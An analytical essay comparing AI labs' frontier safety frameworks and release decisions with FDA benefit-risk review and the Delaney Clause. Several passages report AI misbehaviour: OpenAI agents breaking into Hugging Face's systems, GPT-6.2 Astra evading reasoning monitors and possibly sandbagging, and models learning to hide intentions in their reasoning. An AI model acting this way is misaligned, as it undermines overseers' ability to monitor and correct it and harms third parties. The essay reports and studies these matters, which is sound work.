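| What follows? | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical. | Stronger security, and a written argument before general release that the risk is acceptable. | No release at High until safeguards reduce the risk. At Critical, development stops. |
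| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate, after internal advice. | Internal governance bodies. | Senior leaders. |
| May benefits count? | They are not among the advisory group's factors. The text is silent about the chief executive. | The written argument is about risk. Google has said elsewhere that it weighs benefits too. | Meta calls them important to consider but gives no method. |

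Meta starts from the catastrophes it wants to prevent and describes scenarios that could lead to them. It rates a model Critical if the model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios and Meta could not reduce the risk in the planned release. The word "uniquely" makes the rating depend on what else attackers could use. If a competitor released a model that enabled the same scenario, the rating of Meta's model could fall even though the model had not changed.

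Meta also writes most openly about benefits. It considers them partly to find safeguards that address serious risks while preserving the model's benefits. Benefits therefore affect which safeguards Meta chooses, but they do not allow it to release a model at the High level, however useful, because its rule there is to withhold the model until the risk has fallen.

When Google DeepMind announced its framework in May 2024, it warned that safeguards can slow innovation and keep useful abilities from people, and said it aimed to weigh the overall benefits against the risks. But the written argument that its governance bodies review, which engineers call a safety case, only has to show that the company has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. If the company weighs benefits, it presumably does so when it decides what level is acceptable and how strong its safeguards should be, and outsiders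 cannot see how much the benefits counted.

### What European and American law adds

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning risk on the scale of a whole society. Companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025 and which Meta declined to sign. Under the Code, a company defines tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and leaves a safety margin for uncertainty. It may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess the risk again.

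This step includes no mention of benefits. It also does not set one level of acceptable risk for all companies, so each company writes its own criteria and justifies them to the European authorities.

OpenAI applies the step by considering the scale and probability of harm, with safeguards "proportionate to the level of risk". If a model's residual risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy it unless further safeguards reduce that risk. If it accepts the risk, it records its reasoning and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. This record resembles the right-hand column of the FDA's table, except that nothing requires the company to explain what the public gains in return.

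The same document defines severe harm much more broadly than the Preparedness Framework. It includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage, whereas the Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Yet OpenAI's upper two tiers for biology repeat the Framework's definitions of High and Critical almost word for word, so a model must be just as capable to reach them. The document also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. OpenAI calls its approach to that danger exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests beforehand.

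California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they review their safeguards before deciding on a release. The act sets no limit on the risk, and it neither requires nor forbids developers to consider benefits. A developer could probably comply with a policy that considers only risk or one that openly weighs benefits, as long as it published and followed the policy.

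New York came closer to regulating the release decision itself. The version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". American courts often consider how useful an activity is when they judge whether its risks are unreasonable, so a model's benefits might have counted under this wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the final text omits the ban. From 2027, the act mainly requires companies to publish a framework, follow it and report incidents. Like California's act, it does not specify whether benefits can justify a risk.

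### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Anthropic made the best-known decision of this kind on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time, which it replaced in February 2026, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All of its earlier models had needed only ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

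In one of Anthropic's tests, volunteers spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, about two and a half times as high. The groups were small, so the true difference could be considerably larger or smaller. Even a good plan leaves most of the practical work undone, and terrorists might perform differently from the volunteers.

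*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had done so for every previous model. Anthropic therefore applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold, and released it the same day. Separate programs checked requests and answers, and blocked those that could help someone build such weapons. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways around these filters. It also strengthened its defences against theft of the model, for example by limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held it.

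Anthropic weighed the test results, the quality of its safeguards, and the possibility that the model needed the even stricter ASL-4, which it ruled out. It did not weigh how Opus 4 would benefit programmers or scientists. Under its policy, Anthropic could have released a mediocre model with the same test results and safeguards, whereas the FDA would probably reject a mediocre drug that was as toxic as a good one.

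Benefits did influence the design of the safeguards. Anthropic kept the filters narrow so that Claude would refuse questions on only a small range of topics. A filter that blocked every question about viruses would have been safer, but it would have made the model nearly useless to virologists. Anthropic settled this trade-off while building the filters, so it did not come up again in the release decision.

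Anthropic also treated uncertainty differently than the FDA, which accepts more of it when a disease is serious and patients have few alternatives. Doubt about the threshold could only lead Anthropic to add protection. That is sensible when a mistake could cause many deaths and the extra protection is a small burden. In May 2025 the burden was fairly small, because Anthropic had prepared the safeguards and could launch on time. If the safeguards had not been ready, Anthropic would have faced a much harder choice between a long delay and an unprotected release.

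### How benefits enter anyway

A company that cared only about risk would release no models, so the models' benefits must influence these policies somewhere, and one such place is the position of the threshold. In biology, a model that gives experts a little help stays in the lowest of OpenAI's three legal tiers. OpenAI could have required strict safeguards for such models, since a trained biologist with bad intentions may be more dangerous than a novice. But then it would have had to restrict almost any model that is useful in a laboratory. OpenAI does not say that this is why it set the threshold at help for novices, but if it had placed no value on helping biologists, it would have had little reason not to set the threshold lower.

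Benefits also affect the decision through requirements that safeguards be proportionate. OpenAI asks its advisory group to recommend steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. Avoiding disruption matters only if what would be disrupted has some value. The framework has no rule for how much disruption is too much, so the group has to compare the product's value with the reduction in risk, without calling this a comparison or writing down its estimate of either.

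Sometimes the burden of a safeguard is known. In August 2026 OpenAI began to require monitoring of every token, the small units of text a model processes, during much of the training of its most capable models. According to Constantin, this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI decided that the protection was worth the extra computing power. It might have decided otherwise at 200%, but its framework does not specify how much would be too much.

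The clauses about competitors are the clearest example. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's 2025 policy contained a similar exception. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted them.

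These clauses rest on marginal risk, but a safeguard that prevents little additional harm is still worth keeping if it has no drawbacks. OpenAI has a reason to drop it only because it blocks legitimate requests, delays launches or drives customers to the competitor. The clause does not distinguish between blocking legitimate requests, which is a loss to the public, and losing customers, which is mainly a loss to OpenAI.

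OpenAI wrote the conditions to avoid what it calls a race to the bottom. Staying more protective than the rival keeps OpenAI from having the weakest safeguards in the market, but its safeguards could still decline gradually. If the rival cuts its safeguards again, OpenAI could cut its own and still be slightly more protective. The requirement not to meaningfully increase the overall risk offers some protection, but each small cut might meet it.

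A company's own gains can also influence a decision without appearing in any policy. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a series of incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta said that this was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested these accusations yet, but if they are right, OpenAI did take benefits into account, namely its own.

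### The case for deciding in advance

The main argument for thresholds is that people are bad at judging a product they are about to launch. By then the company has spent months and a lot of money on the model, and its competitors may be about to release theirs. The benefits are easy to list and customers are asking for them, while a pandemic the model might make more likely is hypothetical. If executives are allowed to count benefits at that point, they can probably find enough to justify almost any release. A threshold they published a year earlier is harder to argue away, because everyone can see when they depart from it.

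Drug trials use the same protection. Sarepta had to name the main measure of its Elevidys trial before it saw any results. The measure may have been a poor choice, but nobody chose it to make the therapy look good.

Early thresholds also give a company time to prepare. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level, OpenAI set out how it would strengthen its biology safeguards. Anthropic's filters were ready for Opus 4 because the company had long known what ASL-3 would require.

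OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said the company could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

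OpenAI went further on 18 August, when its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face break-in as the two developments that had made stronger safeguards urgent. The company had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and its largest training run was on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Constantin, the new monitoring had not been running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do.

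OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Four days later, it rated Astra Critical.

The threshold led OpenAI to stop valuable work on its most important product, even though it was only possible that Astra had reached the level the company had defined more than a year earlier. But OpenAI had promised in its 2025 framework to halt until it specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, and it had not defined that standard. It had also written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Instead it worked out the requirements for continuing within weeks, under pressure, with the model already built and a large training run waiting.

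OpenAI has since begun to fill the gap. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of 28 September, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run of this type. The post treats full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as a distant goal because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes protections for each stage: isolated test environments during research, close monitoring when employees use a model, and defences against misuse once the public has it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still arranges its danger tests around the High and Critical levels.

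### Vague words and imperfect tests

Critics object that the thresholds are too vague to bind anyone. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the 2025 version for clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI never states how sure it must be that the safeguards work. OpenAI's announcement of that version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), had promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

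Both views are partly right. OpenAI requires its staff to set a target for how well each safeguard must perform, and it suggests suitable evidence, such as how much effort expert testers need to defeat the safeguard. But its framework contains no figures, so a filter that stops 95% of dangerous requests and one that stops 99.9% could both count as sufficient, although the first lets through 50 times as many. In this respect, the framework's "sufficiently" is no more precise than the FDA's "outweigh".

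The threshold definitions also leave room for judgment. To be rated Critical in cybersecurity, a model must be able to attack "many hardened real-world critical systems" or hardened targets in novel ways. When the security firm Irregular tested GPT-6.2, Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems. But no model successfully attacked a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved, Infobae reports. OpenAI still rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical, which was the cautious reading of "hardened". A company in a greater hurry could have used the same 15 failures to justify the lower rating.

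The tests may also understate what a model can do. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Its scores on some biological tests fell slightly. thezvi mentions the possibility of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. He doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating in biology, but he isn't confident that they don't. Under OpenAI's framework, testers who face this problem should either find a method that overcomes it or assume a cautiously high score. Both are difficult if nobody knows how much the model is holding back.

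To make its judgments less dependent on its own staff, OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro, Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Outside experts can point out when a test result has been interpreted too generously, but they cannot determine how much risk is "sufficiently" small, because that depends on how much risk people are willing to accept and for what benefits.

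Defenders of thresholds can reply that vague wording is a weak reason to prefer an open weighing of benefits. An executive who would stretch the meaning of "hardened" to get a model released could exaggerate the model's benefits even more easily, since companies have no agreed way to measure them. This reply is stronger when a threshold has a concrete consequence, as ASL-3 did, than when the company has yet to write one down.

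## Anthropic's published judgments that benefits justify risks

Anthropic now publishes a comparison of benefits and risks, which OpenAI's framework leaves out. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since February 2026, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the threats that worry Anthropic most, what its models can do, and how well its safeguards work. It must also include a risk-benefit determination, in which Anthropic explains whether and why the benefits justify the risks it has identified.

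In the previous version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic based its rule only on risk, publicly promising not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risks below acceptable levels. The new rules appear in version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The company writes there that it aims to make sure "the benefits of our models exceed their costs" for the world at large. The policy covers only the most severe harms, such as threats to human survival or to the stability of global systems.

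### Why Anthropic changed the rule

Anthropic split its policy in two, mainly because no single company controls the total risk from AI. If one developer paused to build safeguards while the others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. One part of the policy contains plans Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do. The other contains more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Drug companies do not face this problem, because the FDA holds all of them to the same standard. Anthropic thinks the best solution would probably be for outside bodies to judge the safety arguments of every frontier developer.

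Anthropic had also found its thresholds hard to apply. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* supports this account. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. However, it relied on the same survey when it rated this risk as very low in its first Risk Report. Such an overall judgment, though more flexible, needs evidence as much as a threshold does.

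### Promises that depend on competitors

Version 3.4 still commits Anthropic to delay "highly capable" models in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can also make that strong argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. For any model, if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will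 make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of these clauses covers a close race against a careless rival, although Anthropic says it wants to prepare for that situation. In such a race it would "strongly consider" a pause. Since April the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit, but Anthropic was already free to do so.

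The 2025 policy, like OpenAI's framework, already had an exception for careless rivals, so they don't fully explain the rewrite. Anthropic could have kept its promise and used the exception when needed, and by its own account that situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic would have had to invoke an exception to continue under the old policy, but it can now continue unless one of the two scenarios applies.

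### Who writes the report and who approves it

Specialists inside Anthropic assess the risks and draft the report. Other employees look for weak points in it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and appoint some of its directors.

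Anthropic must meet further requirements if it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry but wants to continue partly because its rivals would pose that risk anyway. It must compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its conclusion. It must also report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation, and analyse the benefits of keeping its models or advancing the frontier. If this marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

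These conditions make it harder for Anthropic to excuse a risk by pointing to its rivals, the danger Koessler and colleagues saw in such arguments. But the policy's examples of relevant benefits are Anthropic's mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy, with no mention of patients, programmers or scientists.

Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request a review. Reviewers should address whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks, how strong its reasoning is, whether they disagree with any key claims, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. They also examine Anthropic's redactions. The list of topics does not include the benefits. A reviewer could dispute a claim about benefits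 as a "key claim", but Anthropic chooses reviewers for their experience in testing AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and they may have no special knowledge of whether Claude has advanced medicine.

The FDA weighs a drug's benefits and risks before the drug goes on sale. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but its policy does not require it to discuss the benefits at that point. A new Claude model can therefore be on sale for months before Anthropic publishes a judgment about benefits and risks that covers it.

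### February 2026: the company passes its own test

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic considered four threats. It rated the risk of sabotage by its models, such as distorting safety research, as very low but not negligible. It gave the same rating to the risk that Claude would help people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risk from new kinds of chemical or biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty.

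Anthropic then described an indirect danger. By building powerful models and showing that they make money, it may help other developers build similar ones sooner, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Some developers also train their models on Claude's answers, which Anthropic forbids. The company was unsure whether faster progress makes the world more or less safe, because it leaves less time for research and regulation but might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Anthropic called these effects a meaningful caveat to its low ratings and did not try to estimate their size.

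Anthropic claimed three kinds of benefit, counting only its contributions beyond those of the AI industry as a whole. It puts extra effort into valuable uses of Claude, such as biology and education. It develops safety practices and makes them cheap enough for a competitive business to use, so that other companies can copy them. It also informs governments and the public about what AI can do. Anthropic argued that it could not do these things as well, or at all, without some of the world's most capable models.

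Anthropic listed examples as evidence: it gave nonprofits discounts of 70–75%, more than 10,000 scientists had used its connections to scientific literature in the previous 28 days, it had published methods for training and testing models, and it had supported the bill that became California's transparency act.

These examples show what Anthropic did and how many people used it, but give little information about the results. A drug company that reported only how many people had taken its product would not have shown that the product worked. Anthropic was right to count only its own contribution, which corresponds to asking whether a new drug improves on existing ones. But it didn't estimate what those 10,000 scientists could have done with a rival's model, which it would have needed to do to show such a contribution.

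The determination is two sentences long. Anthropic considered the risks low, apart from the caveat about acceleration. It believed its work so far had passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because that work left the company well placed to do things that might help the public. Anthropic thought a brief case was enough because the risks were low, and it expected the benefits section to matter more if the risks rose.

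### August 2026: higher risk, same conclusion

Anthropic published its second report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its risk rating for misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of all 186 pages, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's main argument still pointed to a very low risk, but the company chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

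The report covered Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic called Model 2. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic planned to use Model 2 only inside the company, so the model could help the public only through what Anthropic did with it, but it could harm people anywhere if it were stolen or escaped.

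thezvi lists eleven items from the report's section on benefits, and most of them concern Anthropic's conduct. The company counted its delay in releasing Mythos Preview, an earlier model, and its refusal to give way on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It counted its safeguards, its work on Claude's character, its publications about risk, and its support for state safety laws. It also counted the proposals for governments that Anthropic (2026) had set out in June, which would oblige developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks and to work with outside evaluators. Only one item, on beneficial deployments, directly concerns what people do with Claude.

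Anthropic again concluded that the benefits of its continued development justify the risks, although the rating for misalignment risk had gone up. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported the company's warning that this conclusion could change as its systems grow more capable. Anthropic had never estimated the size of the benefits, so outsiders cannot tell whether they had grown since February or had always been large enough to justify some extra risk.

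Anthropic did estimate one risk, that a group with ample resources would create and release a biological weapon much worse than COVID-19. According to thezvi, it put the chance that a given group attempts this at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then releases the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying the highest figures gives 1 in 500 per decade for each group, or about 1 in 50 for ten such groups. Anthropic regards this total as a high estimate, but thezvi considers it too low even for a world without AI.

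These figures appear to describe the whole threat rather than the part that Claude adds, but Anthropic could still have used them to compare risks with benefits. The company noted that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected losses. It could have tried to estimate the dollar value of Claude's contribution to medicine or software, and then asked how much extra risk that would justify. None of the benefits that thezvi lists comes with such an estimate.

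The August report also contains much evidence about how Anthropic's safeguards work in practice, some of it embarrassing. Besides the missing filters in The Next Web's headline, Anthropic disclosed a recurring fault in training. Developers watch a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide them. Anthropic had tried to keep the reasoning out of the reward calculation, but it was included in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. The company had previously thought it had eliminated almost all such errors, then found more. The FDA would probably call some of these safeguards uncertain, since Anthropic has struggled to carry them out.

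In October Anthropic published a separate 20-page *Public Benefit Report*. In *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, Davis quotes examples from the report's foreword by Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Claude designed new proteins in the laboratory. In Burkina Faso, a team working with the International Rescue Committee used it to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards, which revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. These examples come closer to what the FDA means by a benefit, because they concern people with a problem that the product helped to solve. But a few successes chosen by the seller cannot show how often Claude helps or what the clinics would have done without it. Anthropic also admitted that its safeguards sometimes block researchers and people defending computer systems, and that verifying these users can take days or weeks.

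### Anthropic's reports in the FDA's table

An FDA reviewer who tried to transfer the two Risk Reports into the agency's table would fill some rows easily and others hardly at all:

| FDA row | What Anthropic provides | Is the row filled? |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | Broad fields of use, such as biology, education and health care, without an account of who needs help and how badly | Almost empty |
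| Current treatment options | Comparisons with the risks of other developers' models, but none with the usefulness of rival or older models | Half filled, on the risk side |
| Benefit | Programmes, user numbers, safety research, political work and the company's place at the frontier | Filled mostly with something of another kind |
| Risk and risk management | Tests, threat scenarios, safeguards, known failures and a rating for each threat | Filled in great detail |
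| Conclusions regarding benefit-risk | A statement that Anthropic's development passes a cost-benefit test | Filled, with little explanation |

The FDA would put evidence that a drug relieves a disease in the benefit row of its table. The main benefit Anthropic cites is its own position among the leading AI companies. It argues that the world is better off with a careful company in that group, and that its models keep it there. The FDA's table does not count the good that a drug company might do with its profits.

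Anthropic's argument is still worth taking seriously. A single drug company has little influence on how dangerous other companies' drugs are, because the FDA controls that. Nobody controls frontier AI in the same way, so one leading developer's example could matter more than any of its products. If other companies adopt Anthropic's defences against misuse, people who have never used Claude are safer.

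This benefit is the same for almost any model, because a merely competitive model keeps Anthropic at the frontier just as a brilliant one does, and a model with unusual dangers might too. An FDA reviewer can approve one toxic cancer drug and reject another because the first helps patients more. Anthropic's argument gives no basis for choosing between two Claude models this way, or for restricting one of them to hospitals and laboratories. It supports a decision to stay in business, and the determinations are about the company's activities as a whole.

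Anthropic also counts some safeguards on both sides of the comparison. Its filters reduce the residual risk from Claude, and it lists the same filters among the benefits. They should count as a benefit only to the extent that they make other companies' models safer. Similarly, a drug company could hardly cite the blood tests that make its drug's risks tolerable as a further reason to approve the drug. In February Anthropic said that some of its methods for assessing and improving models were now widely used, which is relevant evidence, but it did not estimate how much harm they had prevented.

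Anthropic's position at the frontier may also speed up its competitors. thezvi thinks it has pushed OpenAI in particular to move faster. If so, Anthropic's main benefit and the risk it declined to measure come from the same activity, and whether the benefits justify the risks depends on which effect is larger.

### Abandoned promises and a seller's verdict

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the rewrite broke promises on which many people had relied when making important decisions. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy work, later made a similar charge. He objected that version 3 abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it cannot give enough assurance about the risks.

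Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Calvin at length and cited several decisions, which thezvi lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. They include very strict filters on biology, the delay of Mythos, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agrees that these decisions cost Anthropic a lot. They are good evidence that the company will give up money for safety when its leaders think it should. But Calvin's complaint was about what Anthropic must do when its leaders would rather continue. The text of the policy supports his complaint, because Anthropic has no firm duty to delay outside its two competitor scenarios.

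Critics also object to how much discretion the company keeps. In February, Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons covered a model that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, the model must be able to replace a scarce expert, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, though the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. A model that helped such a team greatly without replacing the expert could have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one. Anthropic says the new wording better matches the threat it is concerned about. thezvi finds the new wording reasonable as a description of the main scenario but worries that it leaves out other routes to a weapon. He would like companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, since they will be tempted to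 find excuses when a release is near.

Thezvi responded to the August determination with "They would think that." He does not believe Anthropic can be objective in judging whether the world benefits from Anthropic. He credits the company for publishing so much that reflects badly on it, which partly answers this concern. He also notes that a METR review questioned Anthropic's methods but agreed that the risk was low. But the Trust did not ask for an outside review of the August report, and METR's expertise is in risk, not benefits.

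Anthropic's claims about its political work show why an outside check on the benefits would help. In August, Anthropic counted its opposition to a federal override of state AI laws among its benefits. thezvi later discussed a leaked Anthropic draft bill that would itself have overridden so much state law that he did not think it clearly better than no bill. Anthropic could reply that one good federal law is worth more than several state laws. A reviewer would have to settle that disagreement before counting Anthropic's opposition as a benefit.

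Thezvi sees both sides of Anthropic's claim that the benefits justify the risks, and he thinks much depends on how the company acts in future. The FDA can ask for another trial when it doubts that a drug's benefit will last. In Anthropic's case, the main benefit is the company's good conduct in a race that may get harder, and the 2025 promise would have given outsiders a firmer reason to expect that conduct.

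## Should a model's benefits count in the decision?

Anthropic's determinations contain little about how much good Claude does, but a poor estimate of benefits doesn't make benefits irrelevant. Even if the estimates were excellent, some people would think a model's usefulness shouldn't count in a decision about pandemics or attacks on hospitals. American lawmakers and officials have had the same disagreement over food additives and laboratory research on dangerous germs. In both fields, they have sometimes banned things regardless of their value and sometimes weighed benefits against dangers case by case.

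### The cost of waiting

People can die while a useful product waits for approval. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control that argues against licensing AI, gives the example of beta blockers, which doctors now commonly prescribe for high blood pressure. The FDA approved one of them, propranolol, three years after it reached Europe, and the post cites expert estimates of thousands of deaths a year from delays to such drugs.

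Estimates like these rely on the hindsight that beta blockers work. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, because she thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects, harming about 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them American. If the FDA had hurried every application, Americans would have had beta blockers sooner, but thalidomide would also have gone on sale in the United States.

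Most of the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug go into discovery and trials, and the FDA's own review usually takes less than one. The post is therefore misleading when it also contrasts those years with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model often lasts. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), a study of whether drug-style approval could work for frontier models, likewise finds that the main burden of such systems is the experiments companies must run, rather than the agency's decision. Still, a three-month hold would use up a fifth or more of the useful life of a model that lasts 10 to 15 months.

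The public loses less in those three months than the new model's total value, because people can keep using the old one. If the old model finds 90 of every 100 flaws in a hospital's software and the new one finds 95, the delay leaves five more flaws undetected, not 95.

A second complaint about risk-only rules is that they treat trivial and valuable products alike. If an advertising model and a model that speeds up the search for antibiotics would add equally to the risk of a terrorist attack, a company following these rules must release both or neither.

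Defenders of the rule can answer that the people who might die in the attack face the same danger whatever the model's benefits, just as a speeding car is equally dangerous to a pedestrian whatever the driver's reason for speeding. But legislators let ambulances exceed the speed limit. They define the exception in advance, for a kind of vehicle whose value almost everyone recognises. An AI company could write similar exceptions into its policy long before it had a model to sell. That would let benefits count without giving executives unlimited discretion at launch.

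### The Delaney Clause

The best-known American risk-only rule is the Delaney Clause, which Congress added to food law in 1958. Under it, no food additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. In 1960 Congress extended the rule to colourings in food, drugs and cosmetics. The FDA may not consider how useful an additive is or how small the danger is.

In 1977 the clause led the FDA to propose a ban on saccharin, after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats that ate large amounts of it. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, so diabetics and dieters protested. Congress suspended the ban within the year and required a warning label instead. Later research indicated that the tumours came from a process specific to rats, and Congress dropped the label in 2000.

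The FDA wanted to allow two dyes even though they carried a small risk of cancer. It estimated that one gave a user at most a one in nine million chance of cancer over a lifetime, and the other a one in 19 billion chance. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the Delaney Clause allowed no exception for tiny risks. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and gave them a different safety standard.

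The clause still applies to additives, including Red No. 3, a dye long used in sweets and cocktail cherries. The dye causes thyroid tumours in male rats through a hormonal process that, according to the FDA, does not occur in humans. The agency banned it from cosmetics and skin creams in 1990 but left it in food and in medicines that people swallow. In 2022 advocacy groups petitioned the FDA to ban these uses too, and in January 2025 the agency revoked the remaining approvals, while saying that the evidence did not show a danger to people at the usual levels of exposure. Companies have until January 2027 to remove the dye from food and until January 2028 to remove it from medicines.

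For 35 years, a dye that was banned in lipstick remained legal in food in the United States. Officials still chose when to enforce the rule, although Congress had made it absolute.

Critics often cite the Delaney Clause as proof that ignoring benefits is foolish, but the dyes are weak evidence for this because they have hardly any benefits. The 1987 decision looks absurd because one dye's estimated cancer risk was only one in 19 billion. An agency that considered only the size of the risk would have kept both dyes. AI companies' thresholds already apply only to severe harms, so the criticism that a rule bans trivial risks mostly doesn't apply to them.

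Saccharin is the more relevant case. When a rule takes away something that millions of people value, they press for an exception, and lawmakers tend to give them one. An AI company faces the same kind of pressure from its customers and investors, and it can change its policy without an act of Congress.

### When the useful ability is the dangerous one

In cybersecurity, the benefit and the danger often come from the same ability. The flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found in Firefox, for example, would have been as useful to a criminal as to Mozilla. If OpenAI removed the model's ability to find such flaws, defenders would lose it as well as attackers.

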